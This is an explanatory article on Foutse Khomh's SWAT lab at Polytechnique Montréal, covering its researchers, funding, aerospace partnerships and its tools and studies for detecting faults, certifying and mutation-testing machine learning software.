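# Foutse Khomh's SWAT lab and the researchers it trained in dependable machine learning

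## What is the SWAT lab, and how does it train researchers?

The SoftWare Analytics and Technologies (SWAT) lab is a research group at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school in Quebec, Canada. Foutse Khomh, a professor in the school's Department of Computer and Software Engineering, leads it. The group began by studying the quality of ordinary software. Since about 2018, it has increasingly studied how software that contains machine learning fails and how to test it before people depend on it. The lab calls itself "industrial oriented", and aerospace companies have paid for part of the work. Its members also work on other subjects, and Khomh's publication list in Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts* includes papers on network security, quantum software and video games.

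### Why machine learning strains ordinary testing

A programmer writing a tax calculator follows rules that fix the right output for every income, so a tester can work out an answer by hand and compare it with the program's. In machine learning, the developer supplies examples instead, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (in a neural network, its weights) until the outputs fit those examples. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, describe this change as a move from deduction to induction. Nobody writes down the rule a model uses to tell a pedestrian from a shadow, so a tester has no specification of that behaviour to check against.

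Testers call their source of correct answers an "oracle". A person can label a photograph, at some expense, but nobody knows in advance what the weights should be, so nobody can directly confirm that the code computed them correctly. Training also involves chance. It usually starts from random weights, and two runs of the same correct code can produce different models. A coding mistake that makes the model slightly worse can go unnoticed amid that variation, and Ben Braiek and Khomh warn that such errors "can persist indefinitely". Finding the cause is also laborious. With *n* possible faults in the data and *m* in the model, they count *n* × *m* places to look, so ten of each make a hundred. These are combinations rather than separate faults, but a developer who sees only a bad result has to consider the combinations.

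The vocabulary for these problems comes from research on fault-tolerant computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and lists reliability, safety and maintainability among its attributes. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. The cause is a fault, or bug, which can lie dormant until some input activates it. In a machine learning system, the fault may be in the code, the data, the configuration or the trained model.

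Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues define a silent bug in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) as one that gives wrong results without a crash, a hang or an error message. For example, a developer might shuffle a set of photographs but forget to shuffle the labels with them. The code still runs to the end, and the only sign of trouble is a low accuracy figure. The mistake is in the training program, which prepares the data, defines the network and adjusts its weights to produce the trained model. Tests on the model alone can show that it misreads photographs without showing why.

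### From code smells to machine learning

Khomh defended his doctorate at the University of Montreal in August 2010 and then held a research fellowship at Queen's University in Kingston. He joined Polytechnique as an assistant professor on 1 December 2012, and the group's website went online in February 2013.

The early work was mainly on code smells and release engineering. Code smells are signs of poor design that do not break a program but may make it harder to change, such as a single huge class that does nearly everything. A 2009 paper on whether smelly code changes more often won Khomh and his co-authors a "most influential paper" award ten years later. Release engineering is the work of getting developers' changes to users. Lab members helped to organise the first international workshop on it in 2013, and later studied Mozilla's practice of "patch uplift", which moves urgent Firefox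 fixes ahead of the normal release schedule.

Much of this research relied on repository mining, in which researchers collect the public history of a software project, including its changes, bug reports and fixes, and look for patterns. Ben Braiek, Khomh and Adams (2018) showed in *The Open-Closed Principle of Modern Machine Learning Frameworks* that the method carried over to machine learning almost unchanged. A framework, such as Google's TensorFlow, is a library of ready-made components for building and training models. The three researchers found 104 frameworks on the code-hosting site GitHub and ranked them by stars, the bookmarks that users leave on projects they like. From the most popular, they chose ten run by companies and ten run by communities. For each framework, they defined the core contributors as the smallest group that had made at least 90% of the contributions. They identified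 598 core contributors in total and looked up their employers and professions on LinkedIn and Google Scholar.

Company-backed frameworks first appeared in this sample in 2013 and had since come to outnumber community ones. None of the ten company frameworks built on a community one, but the community frameworks PyTorch, Torch, MXNet and Keras built on company software and received more than half of their changes from company-sponsored developers. Academic and industrial researchers wrote almost all the code in community projects, while industrial researchers contributed about as much as engineers in company projects. Ben Braiek and colleagues inferred from who writes the code and how companies sell computing power that free frameworks might tie users to their makers' cloud services, but they did not measure how hard it is to move a model elsewhere. Stars are also a measure of interest in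 a framework rather than how much people use it.

The study's subject was new for the lab, but its questions were ones a software engineer would ask about any open-source project, namely who writes the software and for whom. By the end of the same year, Ben Braiek and Khomh had turned to whether the software works and posted their survey of testing. In *The Diversity Crisis of Software Engineering for AI* (2020), Adams and Khomh used the framework data again to argue that dependence on a few companies and on highly specialised staff is itself a lack of diversity. They recommended teaching undergraduates more AI and setting common standards under a neutral consortium.

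Three research chairs, which fund a named professor's programme, followed the change of subject:

- In February 2019 Khomh received the FRQ-IVADO chair on software quality assurance for machine learning applications, from Quebec's research fund and the Montréal data-science institute IVADO. According to IVADO's *Foutse Khomh*, its aims include detecting and correcting bias as well as better development and testing. Polytechnique Montréal names three people on its research staff: Khomh, the postdoctoral fellow Md Saidur Rahman and Ben Braiek, then a master's student.
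- In December 2021 came a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, from a national programme for AI researchers. Polytechnique Montréal (2021) described it as five years of support for Khomh and SWAT members, with the certification of AI systems as an objective. Khomh said then that "a lot remains to be done".
- In June 2024 he received a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair on trustworthy intelligent software systems.

Khomh's news page also lists a $124.5 million federal grant in 2023 for R3AI, a project on "robust, reasoning, and responsible AI". R3AI is much broader than SWAT, so the grant amount doesn't indicate the lab's budget.

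Le An made the same shift. An wrote a master's thesis on sorting bug reports (2015) and a doctoral thesis on release practices (2019), spent a year in industry, and came back to study machine learning for safety-critical systems.

### Theses, postdocs and shared papers

Students train mainly by working on a thesis project and publishing papers along the way. In Polytechnique Montréal's catalogue, Ben Braiek's publications start with the framework study in 2018. Two testing and debugging tools followed in 2019, the year of the master's degree. Ben Braiek's 2022 doctoral thesis has nearly the same title as the master's thesis, and the work in between extends to aircraft simulation and design. Ben Braiek also helped newer master's students, as second author on a 2020 paper by Hadhemi Jebnoun and a 2022 paper by Ahmed Haj Yahmed.

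Postdocs work in the same way. The lab had two named Rahman, who are easy to confuse when reading its papers. Md Saidur Rahman, the fellow on the 2019 chair, led a study of practitioners' experience with machine learning and worked with Jebnoun on duplicated code in deep learning projects. Masud Rahman, who publishes as M. M. Rahman, studied bugs that developers cannot reproduce and worked with Jebnoun on code smells in deep learning programs.

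Before becoming a research associate at Polytechnique, Amin Nikanjam earned a doctorate at Iran University of Science and Technology, worked as an assistant professor at K. N. Toosi University of Technology and was an invited researcher at the University of Montréal. Nikanjam repeatedly co-wrote papers with Mohammad Mehdi Morovati, Florian Tambon and several other doctoral students, which suggests that Nikanjam, who was neither a student nor the head of the lab, gave them a good deal of day-to-day guidance.

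| Researcher | Position in the lab | Dates | Thesis or main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houssem Ben Braiek | Master's, then doctoral student | Degrees in July 2019 and August 2022 | *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems* (doctorate) |
| Amin Nikanjam | Research associate | Papers with the lab from 2021 or earlier; now at Huawei Canada | Finding faults in deep learning and reinforcement learning programs |
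| Mohammad Mehdi Morovati | Doctoral student | Degree in December 2024 | Detecting, characterising and locating faults in machine learning software |
| Florian Tambon | Doctoral student | Degree in September 2024 | *Who Tests the Testers?*, on whether tests of deep learning models can be trusted |
| Moses Openja | Master's, then doctoral student | Master's in August 2021; doctorate apparently unfinished | How developers test machine learning; fairness |

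Openja's status is the least certain. The profile *Moses Openja* on the website of ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference held in April 2026, still lists "Ph.D. Student", and no record of a doctorate has appeared, although researchers write such profiles themselves and may not update them. The lab's members page doesn't resolve this because its latest graduation is from March 2025, it still lists Nikanjam as a current member, and it lists one 2024 doctoral graduate as both an alumnus and a student.

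The page is more useful for earlier years. It lists 18 people who earned doctorates at SWAT Lab between December 2015 and January 2025, five of them in 2024. Several stayed at the lab for another stage of training, including Ben Braiek and Openja, who stayed after their master's degrees, and An, who stayed twice. This helps explain why methods pass so easily from one thesis to the next.

### SE4AI

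Thesis work trains the lab's students as specialists, and they can get broader training by joining SE4AI (software engineering for AI), a programme that Khomh helped to found but does not run. Polytechnique Montréal's *NSERC CREATE program* (2021) lists Emad Shihab of Concordia University as the lead applicant and Khomh as a co-applicant. Researchers from Queen's University and the University of Alberta also take part. *Funding decision*, from NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, lists the award as $1.65 million, which Polytechnique said would cover six years.

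Abdellatif, Ghiasi and colleagues (2024), in *SE4AI*, describe the curriculum. The programme runs alongside an ordinary master's or doctorate, and they expected it to train about 70 people in six years. All trainees take two courses:

- "Engineering AI-Based Software Systems" follows a system from requirements and architecture through data validation to deployment and maintenance, including what to do when the data in use drifts away from the data in training.
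- "Social Aspects of AI-Based Systems" covers human rights, employment, regulation and Indigenous perspectives on AI, among other topics.

In both, students carry out projects and read, summarise and criticise articles before each class. They also complete at least two of five modules, each a week or two long, on topics such as entrepreneurship, technical writing and explaining an AI system's output. Internships are optional.

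The engineering course covers testing and deployment together as one of its ten topics, so a student who wants to study testing in depth still has to do so in the thesis. But coursework did contribute to research. SWAT students co-authored two of the published projects that Abdellatif and colleagues cite. One examined bugs inside PyTorch, replicating earlier research on another framework, and the other tested whether combining several ways of cleaning data makes models fairer.

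There is little evidence that the programme works. The people who teach it surveyed 18 first-year trainees, and nine replied. Seven strongly recommended the programme and two recommended it; eight said it helped them recognise and address social issues in AI. They asked for more internships, more practice in deploying and monitoring models, and more contact between the universities. The survey measured satisfaction rather than skill, and Abdellatif and colleagues said they planned a fuller study that would include employers.

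### DEEL and the aerospace connection

The testing problem is especially acute for aircraft makers, who must certify their software by formally demonstrating to an authority that it meets safety requirements. DEEL (DEpendable and Explainable Learning) brings them together with academics to work on this problem. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute that helps manage DEEL, the programme is based in Toulouse and Montréal and started in 2018 with a budget of €30 million and 27 partners.

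The Quebec project is a smaller part with its own schedule. IID (2020), Université Laval's data institute, announced that François Laviolette of Laval would direct 20 research teams from five Quebec universities, working with Thales Canada, CAE, Bombardier and Bell Textron Canada. IID's *DEEL*, a review at the end of the first phase in December 2025, reports that the four companies and public funders invested $6.7 million and that the project produced more than 67 publications, 7 master's degrees, 24 doctorates and 6 postdoctoral fellowships. These totals cover all the teams, and SWAT's share is not public. Khomh leads the research on reliability in the next phase, from 2026 to 2031.

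DEEL offered students industrial problems and a salary or stipend, and it didn't require every paper to be about aircraft. Tambon took part as a doctoral student. Openja, Khomh and four co-authors thank DEEL and its four companies for supporting *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023), which is about how developers in general test machine learning software.

As part of the project, Tambon and two other doctoral students, Gabriel Laberge and Paulina Stevia Nouwou Mindom, wrote the lab's 2022 review of research on certifying machine learning. They wrote it with An, Nikanjam, Khomh, Laviolette and three other recurring collaborators, Giuliano Antoniol, Ettore Merlo and Yann Pequignot. Antoniol, of Polytechnique, supervised Tambon jointly with Khomh and had earlier worked with the lab on code smells. Merlo, also of Polytechnique, directs a DEEL student project on avionics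 and has worked with the lab on logging for audits of machine learning applications. Pequignot worked with Laberge and Khomh on explaining model predictions, in particular on what to conclude when equally good models yield different explanations.

Other partners work with the lab on particular subjects. Heng Li of Polytechnique works with SWAT students on software logs, the records that programs keep as they run, and on detecting anomalies in them. Zhen Ming Jiang co-authored Morovati's benchmark of machine learning bugs and Openja's testing study. Hironori Washizaki worked with Khomh on reusable design patterns for machine learning applications and joined Md Saidur Rahman's study of practitioners. Paolo Arcaini and Fuyuki Ishikawa are more recent partners. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for locating and repairing the parts of a neural network that make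 its decisions unfair.

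## How did the lab learn to find faults in machine learning programs?

Houssem Ben Braiek, Amin Nikanjam and Mohammad Mehdi Morovati worked on faults in much the same way. They collected bugs that developers had reported, wrote automatic checks for them and tested the checks on known faults. All three relied on a 2020 fault taxonomy from outside the lab. Nargiz Humbatova, Gunel Jahangirova and colleagues had built it by classifying 375 faulty pieces of code with the help of 20 developers, and 21 other developers confirmed the categories.

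Such checks matter most for silent bugs, because nothing else draws attention to them. Tambon and colleagues looked for these bugs inside a framework by gathering 1,168 closed issues about Keras, TensorFlow's simplified programming interface. They found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs. They sorted the bugs into categories, proposed a scale for their impact and surveyed developers, who generally agreed with both. The sample can only include bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so it does not show how many remain undiscovered.

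A developer can't do much about a bug inside TensorFlow. The lab's tools deal with the developer's own training program.

### TheDeepChecker

In 2019 Ben Braiek and Khomh released TFCheck, a library that takes measurements while a TensorFlow program trains and applies rules to them. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) describe a much fuller tool, TheDeepChecker, in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*. To build it, they searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for TensorFlow examples of the fault types in the taxonomy that don't crash a program, and collected 155 bug reports. They then consulted textbooks, lectures and practitioners' blogs to find out how experts recognise each problem.

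The tool uses property-based testing. A tester can't predict which numbers a random generator of probabilities will produce, but can check that they all lie between 0 and 1. Similarly, a tester can't predict a network's final weights, but can check for the properties of a healthy training run.

TheDeepChecker runs its first checks before training. It examines whether the inputs are on a common scale, whether a few classes dominate the labels, and whether the starting weights differ from one another and have roughly the spread researchers recommend. It also checks the starting loss, the measure of the model's error that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class.

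An untrained classifier should give each of *L* equally common classes a probability of about 1/*L*, so Ben Braiek and Khomh put the expected starting loss at −log(1/*L*). With ten classes, that is ln 10, or about 2.30. If the developer has mistakenly added up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, a batch of 32 would start at about 74 and a batch of 64 at about 147. TheDeepChecker doubles the batch size and checks whether the loss also doubles, which separates this mistake from other causes of a high starting loss, such as bad initial weights.

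In this phase, the network also has to memorise a few examples per class, and a sound network should reach 100% accuracy on them. Failure means that something is wrong with the program or its settings, but doesn't show what.

To narrow down the cause, TheDeepChecker trains the network on a single batch and watches its internal values:

- Each update should change a layer's weights by between 0.01% and 10% of their size. Smaller changes mean that the layer has practically stopped learning, and larger ones that training is unstable.
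- At least half of the neurons in a layer should produce something other than zero. A neuron that always outputs zero contributes nothing.
- Loss and accuracy should move together. If they don't, the developer may have chosen the wrong loss function or made a mistake in calculating accuracy.

Training is noisy, so one odd step is weak evidence of a fault. The tool therefore keeps the last ten states of the network and reports a problem only if it persists.

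Some faults appear only in a full training run. For example, if a program shuffles photographs without their labels, it creates new wrong pairs on every pass through the data, so the loss at the start of each pass never improves. TheDeepChecker tests for this after the earlier phases. It also checks whether altered training examples have made the model worse on the original data, and whether the network behaves differently once training mode is off. The last check is necessary because some components, such as dropout, which disables random neurons, operate only during training.

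The checks made a training step about ten times slower on average. For the larger of two image classifiers, the checks before training took 21 seconds, the single-batch phase 83 seconds and the final phase 27 minutes.

Ben Braiek and Khomh evaluated the tool by planting one fault at a time in three working programs, which estimated cars' fuel efficiency, read handwritten digits and classified small colour photographs. They reported the tool's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of expected alarms that it raised).

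| Planted fault | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coding mistakes | 90% | 96.4% |
| Poor settings, such as an excessive learning rate | 77% | 83.3% |

These percentages count checks rather than programs, and an alarm about a general symptom, such as a slowly falling loss, could count as correct. In 3 of the 26 programs with coding mistakes, no alarm was specific to the planted fault. Two of the three applied softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, twice in a row. TheDeepChecker flagged slow learning in the last layer of both, which might have helped a developer find the fault.

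Ben Braiek and Khomh compared TheDeepChecker with Amazon SageMaker Debugger, a commercial service that applies rules to saved training data, on 20 real faulty programs. TheDeepChecker detected the known bug in 7 of 10 programs from Stack Overflow and 8 of 10 from GitHub, while Amazon's tool detected it in 6 of 10 in each group. The difference was three programs, and Ben Braiek and Khomh themselves decided which alarms matched which bugs. They couldn't count false alarms because real programs may contain faults that nobody has found yet.

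But TheDeepChecker's alarms were often more informative. One developer had calculated accuracy from raw scores instead of probabilities. Amazon's tool reported only that the weights varied abnormally. TheDeepChecker reported that loss and accuracy were unrelated, which leads fairly directly to the faulty line.

Two professional engineers also tried to repair the ten Stack Overflow programs by following TheDeepChecker's messages. In four programs, the loss had been growing out of control, and people on the forum had suggested a lower learning rate or a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). The engineers traced the problem in three of the four to badly scaled inputs. In one, they ended up raising the learning rate, the opposite of the forum's advice. They failed to fix the main fault in two other programs, where the loss calculation could take the logarithm of zero.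 Nobody attempted the same repairs without the tool, so it's hard to know how much of the engineers' success came from their own experience.

### NeuraLint

TheDeepChecker has to run a program to test it, but many faulty programs crash before training starts, for instance because one layer produces data in a shape that the next can't accept. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced NeuraLint, a tool for such programs that checks the code for faults without running it.

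NeuraLint first converts the program into a graph. The nodes stand for the layers, loss function, optimiser and data, and the edges show how they connect. It then applies graph transformations, which are rules that find a pattern in a graph and change it. Here, the pattern describes a fault, and the change is a label on the faulty node. One rule looks for a layer followed by two activation functions, which transform a layer's output. The second function is redundant unless another layer with its own weights comes between them, so the rule excludes that case. When no more rules apply, NeuraLint gathers the labels into a report. The whole process took about two seconds per program.

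Judging by the order of the publications, the method probably came from Nikanjam's earlier work on verifying software with graph transformations.

NeuraLint has 23 rules, which the team drew from collections of bugs, research papers and the frameworks' tutorials. Fourteen concern errors, typically ones like using softmax in a network with a single output. Softmax makes the outputs add up to 1, so a single output is always 1, whatever the input, and the network can't learn. The other nine rules concern inefficient design, and most come from successful image-recognition networks. One is that the number of filters, the pattern detectors in such a network, should grow from layer to layer, though a program that breaks this rule can still work.

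NeuraLint found the planted faults in all 28 artificial programs that the team wrote. In 34 real programs with 44 known faults, it found 31 of the faults, a recall of 70.5%. It did best on programs from Stack Overflow posts with an accepted answer (20 of 26 faults) and worst on the more complex programs from GitHub (5 of 10). It also reported 33 problems that no user had mentioned, 29 of them in design. Two of the researchers checked the output by hand and found no false alarms, so they report 100% precision.

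Nikanjam and colleagues attribute the perfect precision to NeuraLint reporting only violations of its rules. This means that it applied the rules correctly, but not that every developer would have wanted to change the code. The team selected the test programs from 1,415 posts and code samples, leaving out, among others, those whose faults NeuraLint was not designed to find. They estimate that the rules deal with categories containing 51.7% of the faulty programs in the taxonomy. NeuraLint's recall on faulty programs in general would presumably be lower than 70.5%.

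The "known" fault in a program is also difficult to determine. The paper opens with a program that tells oranges from apples, and identifies three problems in it: the loss function doesn't suit softmax, the number of filters decreases, and the filter size decreases. NeuraLint detected all three. But the advice on Stack Overflow was to simplify the network and change the optimiser, so the evaluation records the known fault as missed.

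### defect4ML

The developers of both tools complained of having too few real faults to test them on. Morovati, who had worked on NeuraLint, set out to supply more. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) presents defect4ML, a benchmark of 100 bugs in programs that use TensorFlow or Keras, 62 from GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow.

The team wanted the benchmark to be relevant, reproducible, fair to different tools, verifiable and easy to use. To be included, a bug had to involve machine learning rather than an ordinary programming slip, run on Python 3.6 or later, and come with enough information to recover the data and the exact library versions. Versions are important because frameworks change quickly. According to earlier research cited by Morovati and colleagues, about 26% of TensorFlow's operations changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0.

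Morovati and colleagues inspected 1,777 candidate bugs from GitHub and 1,296 from Stack Overflow, including bugs from five existing collections, but only 3.48% and 2.93%, respectively, met their criteria. None of the 169 bugs they examined from the data behind the 2020 taxonomy did. The paper presents these percentages as rates of reproducibility, but they partly reflect the other criteria, since a bug in a different framework would have been excluded even if it was easy to reproduce.

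For each bug, defect4ML provides the faulty program, a corrected version, the data, a list of library versions and a test that triggers the failure. Accuracy varies from run to run, so the tests for bugs that reduce accuracy usually run each version ten times and compare the averages. One bug is in a small network that should learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network's final activation function is wrong, so the loss never changes, and no error message appears.

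The fixes are less certain than the bugs. Only ten of the GitHub programs had tests that could confirm the fix. For the others, the team relied on the developer's description of the change, and for bugs from Stack Overflow, on the answer the questioner had accepted. The bugs were also hard to classify. When two researchers independently assigned fault types to the first quarter of them, their agreement was 58% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance. It rose to 88.7% over the full set after they discussed their differences.

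The defect4ML benchmark covers 30 types of fault, but all 100 bugs affect whether the model gives correct results, and none is primarily about fairness, robustness or privacy. Eighteen of the bugs come from the programs used to evaluate NeuraLint, so the benchmark wouldn't be an entirely new test of that tool.

Morovati later extended the search for faults beyond the model to the data and the computer on which the finished system runs. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes FL4Deep, which links facts about the code, data, software versions and training run in a knowledge graph and uses rules to infer and rank likely faults. On 100 faulty scripts, it beat four earlier tools on three of six fault types: data (84%), mismatched libraries (100%) and loss functions (69%). The other tools don't look for mismatched libraries, and FL4Deep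 led on loss functions by one script, with 11 of 16 against 10. Only 20 of the scripts were original Stack Overflow posts, and the team made the other 80 by planting new faults in those 20, as in mutation testing. The comparison did not include NeuraLint or TheDeepChecker.

### Tests by other researchers

Some of the researchers behind the 2020 taxonomy later examined the benchmarks the field relied on. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) manually analysed 490 faults from five benchmarks and judged 305 suitable for their study. They compared each fault with the bug report or post it came from and tried to reproduce it. Only 15.4% met their conditions for realism, and their attempts to reproduce the faults succeeded in just 54% of cases.

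These totals cover five benchmarks and are not a score for defect4ML. But the same criticism could apply to its Stack Overflow bugs because of how Morovati and colleagues prepared them. Most posts contained only a fragment of code, which the team completed with default settings. If a post didn't describe its data, they tried a popular public dataset and kept the bug if it had the same cause or symptom. The resulting bugs run reliably but may differ somewhat from the ones the developers had. This is less of a problem for the GitHub bugs, which come with the project as it was just before the fix.

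Humbatova and colleagues also compared tools for locating faults, including NeuraLint, on a mixture of real and artificial faults in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024). The best tool on average was DeepFD, from outside the lab, which runs a program and uses machine learning to recognise faults from measurements such as the loss and accuracy after each pass through the data. The nine real faults came from DeepFD's own dataset, which may have given it an advantage. DeepFD had done far worse in the test of FL4Deep, where it found 2 of 26 faults in activation functions and none of the 39 involving data or libraries. Because results depend so much on the choice of faults, a developer can't use NeuraLint's 70.5% and TheDeepChecker's 15 out of 20, each measured on a particular set of programs, to decide which tool is better.

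## How did the lab examine tests, certification and fairness?

An authority that approves aircraft needs evidence that the software is safe enough to fly. A tool such as TheDeepChecker can show a developer that a program contains a fault, but a list of repaired faults doesn't provide that evidence. Florian Tambon and other students in the DEEL aerospace project studied what such evidence could look like. Moses Openja studied what developers test in practice, and later how to repair a model that treats groups of people unequally.

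### The certification review

Existing certification standards depend on engineers being able to write down the safety requirements and trace them to the code. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, includes a criterion under which developers test the conditions that contribute to each decision in a program. A neural network makes its decisions through learned weights, so it has no such list of conditions to test.

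Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed what researchers had proposed instead. (This is the lab's certification review, which reached its final form in 2022.) They searched seven databases for papers from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport, and got 13,464 results, most of them irrelevant hits from Google Scholar. After several rounds of selection, in which two people scored each remaining paper for quality, they had 213 papers. They added four that the selected papers often cited, for a total of 217, and sorted them into six groups:

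- Robustness: whether a model still works on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs that an attacker has altered.
- Uncertainty: whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
- Explainability: whether people can understand why a model made a decision.
- Verification: mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour, and testing.
- Safe reinforcement learning: how to keep a system that learns by trial and error from taking dangerous actions.
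- Direct certification: proposals for a certification process as a whole.

Only 14 papers belonged to the last group. Most of them adapted existing ideas, such as the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, and they contained few if any detailed practical cases. This count may be slightly low because Tambon and colleagues excluded position and workshop papers, where early proposals often appear. One proposal was to put the network inside a conventional system that monitors for problems and switches to a backup, so that an authority would have to certify only the monitor. Tambon and colleagues point out that this helps only if the monitor is easier to certify than the network.

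They concluded that no standard for certifying machine learning existed in 2021, and found several reasons why the research was not leading to one. Only about a fifth of the datasets came from driving or aviation. The most common were general collections of small images, such as handwritten digits, which are easy to experiment on but are little help in judging whether a car will detect a pedestrian. About 60% of the papers came only from university researchers, who often lack access to industrial data.

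Strong mathematical guarantees existed for robustness but not for other properties, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually tested a detector by training a network on one dataset and checking whether the detector rejected images from another. This can show which of two detectors is better, but an aircraft maker needs to know how often a detector will miss an unfamiliar input in flight, and the second dataset can't represent every input the aircraft might encounter.

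The six groups of researchers also worked mostly in isolation, although a real system would need all of their methods at once. One study in the review showed that an input both unfamiliar and deliberately altered could fool the detectors built for each problem. Tambon and colleagues wanted a common standard eventually, but thought it more realistic in the short term to adapt methods to the constraints of one industrial partner at a time. They recommended DEEL, which funded the review, as an example of such cooperation.

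### Probabilistic mutation testing

Testing was one of the fields that lacked guarantees. A model may pass its tests because it is good or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing is meant to distinguish these cases by introducing small faults, called mutations, and measuring the share of them that the tests detect, called the mutation score.

In ordinary software, a test detects a mutation if the altered program gives a different output from the original. This doesn't work for neural networks, because two correct training runs also give different outputs. DeepCrime, a 2021 tool from Humbatova, Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella, therefore compares groups of networks. It trains 20 normal and 20 mutated ones and counts the mutation as detected if their accuracy on the test set differs by at least half a standard deviation and the difference is statistically significant (*p* below 0.05).

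In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) showed that the verdict can still depend on which 20 networks are in each group. They trained 200 normal networks to read handwritten digits, and 200 more for each of five mutations that removed some of the training data. They then repeatedly drew groups of 20 and applied DeepCrime's test. The second column of the table gives the results, and the third gives the verdict on the single set of networks that DeepCrime's developers had published.

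| Training data removed | Comparisons that detected a mutation | Verdict on the published networks | Similarity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – | 0.76 |
| 3.12% | 13% | Missed | 0.91 |
| 9.29% | 45% | Detected | 1.00 |
| 12.38% | 47% | Missed | 1.00 |
| 18.57% | 85% | Detected | 1.05 |
| 30.93% | 100% | Detected | Above 2 |

The 6% false alarm rate on normal networks is about what a 5% significance threshold would produce. The middle rows are more of a problem, because two teams with the same program, data and tests could easily reach opposite verdicts. On the published networks, the test detected the smaller loss of data but missed the larger one.

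Tambon and colleagues replace the verdict with an estimate of π, the probability that a comparison detects the mutation. They make *N* comparisons, each with a fresh random draw of networks, and count the *k* that detect it. If every value of π was equally plausible beforehand, the updated estimate follows a standard probability curve, the Beta distribution:

π ~ Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *N* − *k*), with mean (1 + *k*) / (2 + *N*)

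If, to use invented numbers, 7 of 10 comparisons detect a mutation, the curve is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 8/12, or 0.67, and π has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.39 and 0.89. With a yes-or-no test, the result would have been only "detected" or "missed", depending on the sample drawn.

More comparisons make the curve narrower, but they reuse the same trained networks, so the estimate can look more certain than it is. Tambon and colleagues correct for this by resampling the networks 100 times, calculating a curve each time and averaging the curves.

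They also provide a way to turn the curve back into a decision. They measure its distance *H* from two ideal curves, one for a mutation that no comparison detects and one for a mutation that every comparison detects. The distance (the Hellinger distance) is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. The similarity ratio is

*R* = *H*(curve, never detected) / *H*(curve, always detected)

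A ratio above 1 means the curve is closer to "always detected". In the invented example, the distances are about 0.97 and 0.72, so *R* is 1.34. The new mutation score is the share of mutations whose ratio exceeds a threshold the user chooses. Tambon and colleagues suggest 1.15 as a cautious choice. At that threshold, only the largest of the five data losses counts as detected, and the score for these five mutations drops from 3/5 to 1/5 with the same test set.

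The ratio depends on the number of comparisons. If 70 of 100 comparisons had detected the invented mutation, the rate would be the same, but a single curve would be so narrow that it hardly overlapped with either ideal, and *R* would fall to about 1.00. Tambon and colleagues based their suggested thresholds partly on their own results, so the thresholds suit their settings but may not suit others. The probability π also depends on the size of the groups. With much larger groups, the measured difference would be close to its true value, so π would approach 0 if the mutation's true effect were below half a standard deviation and 1 if it were above.

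They tried the method on three models: the digit reader, a film recommender and a network that estimates where a person is looking. Although they give the number of mutation types as eight, they list nine:

- three that change the training data, by altering labels, removing examples or making rare classes rarer
- four that change how the network is built or trained, through its starting weights, activation function, loss function or optimiser
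- two that damage a finished network, by adding noise to its weights or disabling neurons.

The results were similar to those in the table. For instance, when they replaced the digit reader's activation function with each of five alternatives, the older test detected all five changes, but the ratio gave clear evidence for only two.

The main drawback is the amount of training. The method used 200 trained networks for each normal or mutated version, ten times as many as DeepCrime, so the table alone required 1,200 training runs. That is manageable for a small digit reader, but if one run took a day, the experiment would take 1,200 machine-days. Once the networks are trained, a decision takes about a minute per mutation. Tambon and colleagues found that the estimates became fairly stable with about 190 networks, and that mutations of medium strength, where a reliable estimate is most useful,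 tended to need the most networks. They hoped to reduce the number of runs by predicting how mutations behave. Other researchers have also tried to speed up mutation analysis, for example by grouping neurons and mutations in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025).

Even a stable mutation score depends on which faults the tester plants. A test set will score better against crude faults than subtle ones, and neither score shows how well it would catch the mistakes developers make. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mutation. Annibale Panichella and Cynthia Liem have argued that training data resembles a test suite, so removing some of it changes the tests rather than the program. Tambon and colleagues reply that the data determines what the network learns and is therefore part of its specification.

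### What open-source developers test

In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and four co-authors examined whether developers use the techniques that researchers propose. They started with the 500 most-starred of nearly 30,000 machine learning projects on GitHub and kept those that contained a working model, had at least five test files and met several other conditions. Eleven projects remained, including a self-driving platform, a speech recogniser and a tool for drug discovery. Six people then labelled a random sample of 1,588 test cases.

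They found 15 categories of testing strategy, and most were familiar from ordinary software. About a quarter of the tests were "negative" tests, which feed a program invalid input and check that it responds properly. Another 17% used "oracle approximation", which accepts any answer close enough to the expected one. A typical rule is

|result − expected| < *a* + *r* × |expected|

where the developer chooses the absolute tolerance *a* and the relative tolerance *r*. This is a simple way to deal with randomness and rounding, but a tolerance that is too generous will also let through a silent fault that makes a model only slightly worse.

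Mutation testing is not among the 15 categories, so the study provides no evidence that it had become routine. Some teams may still have used it, since a team can run a mutation tool without leaving a trace in its test files.

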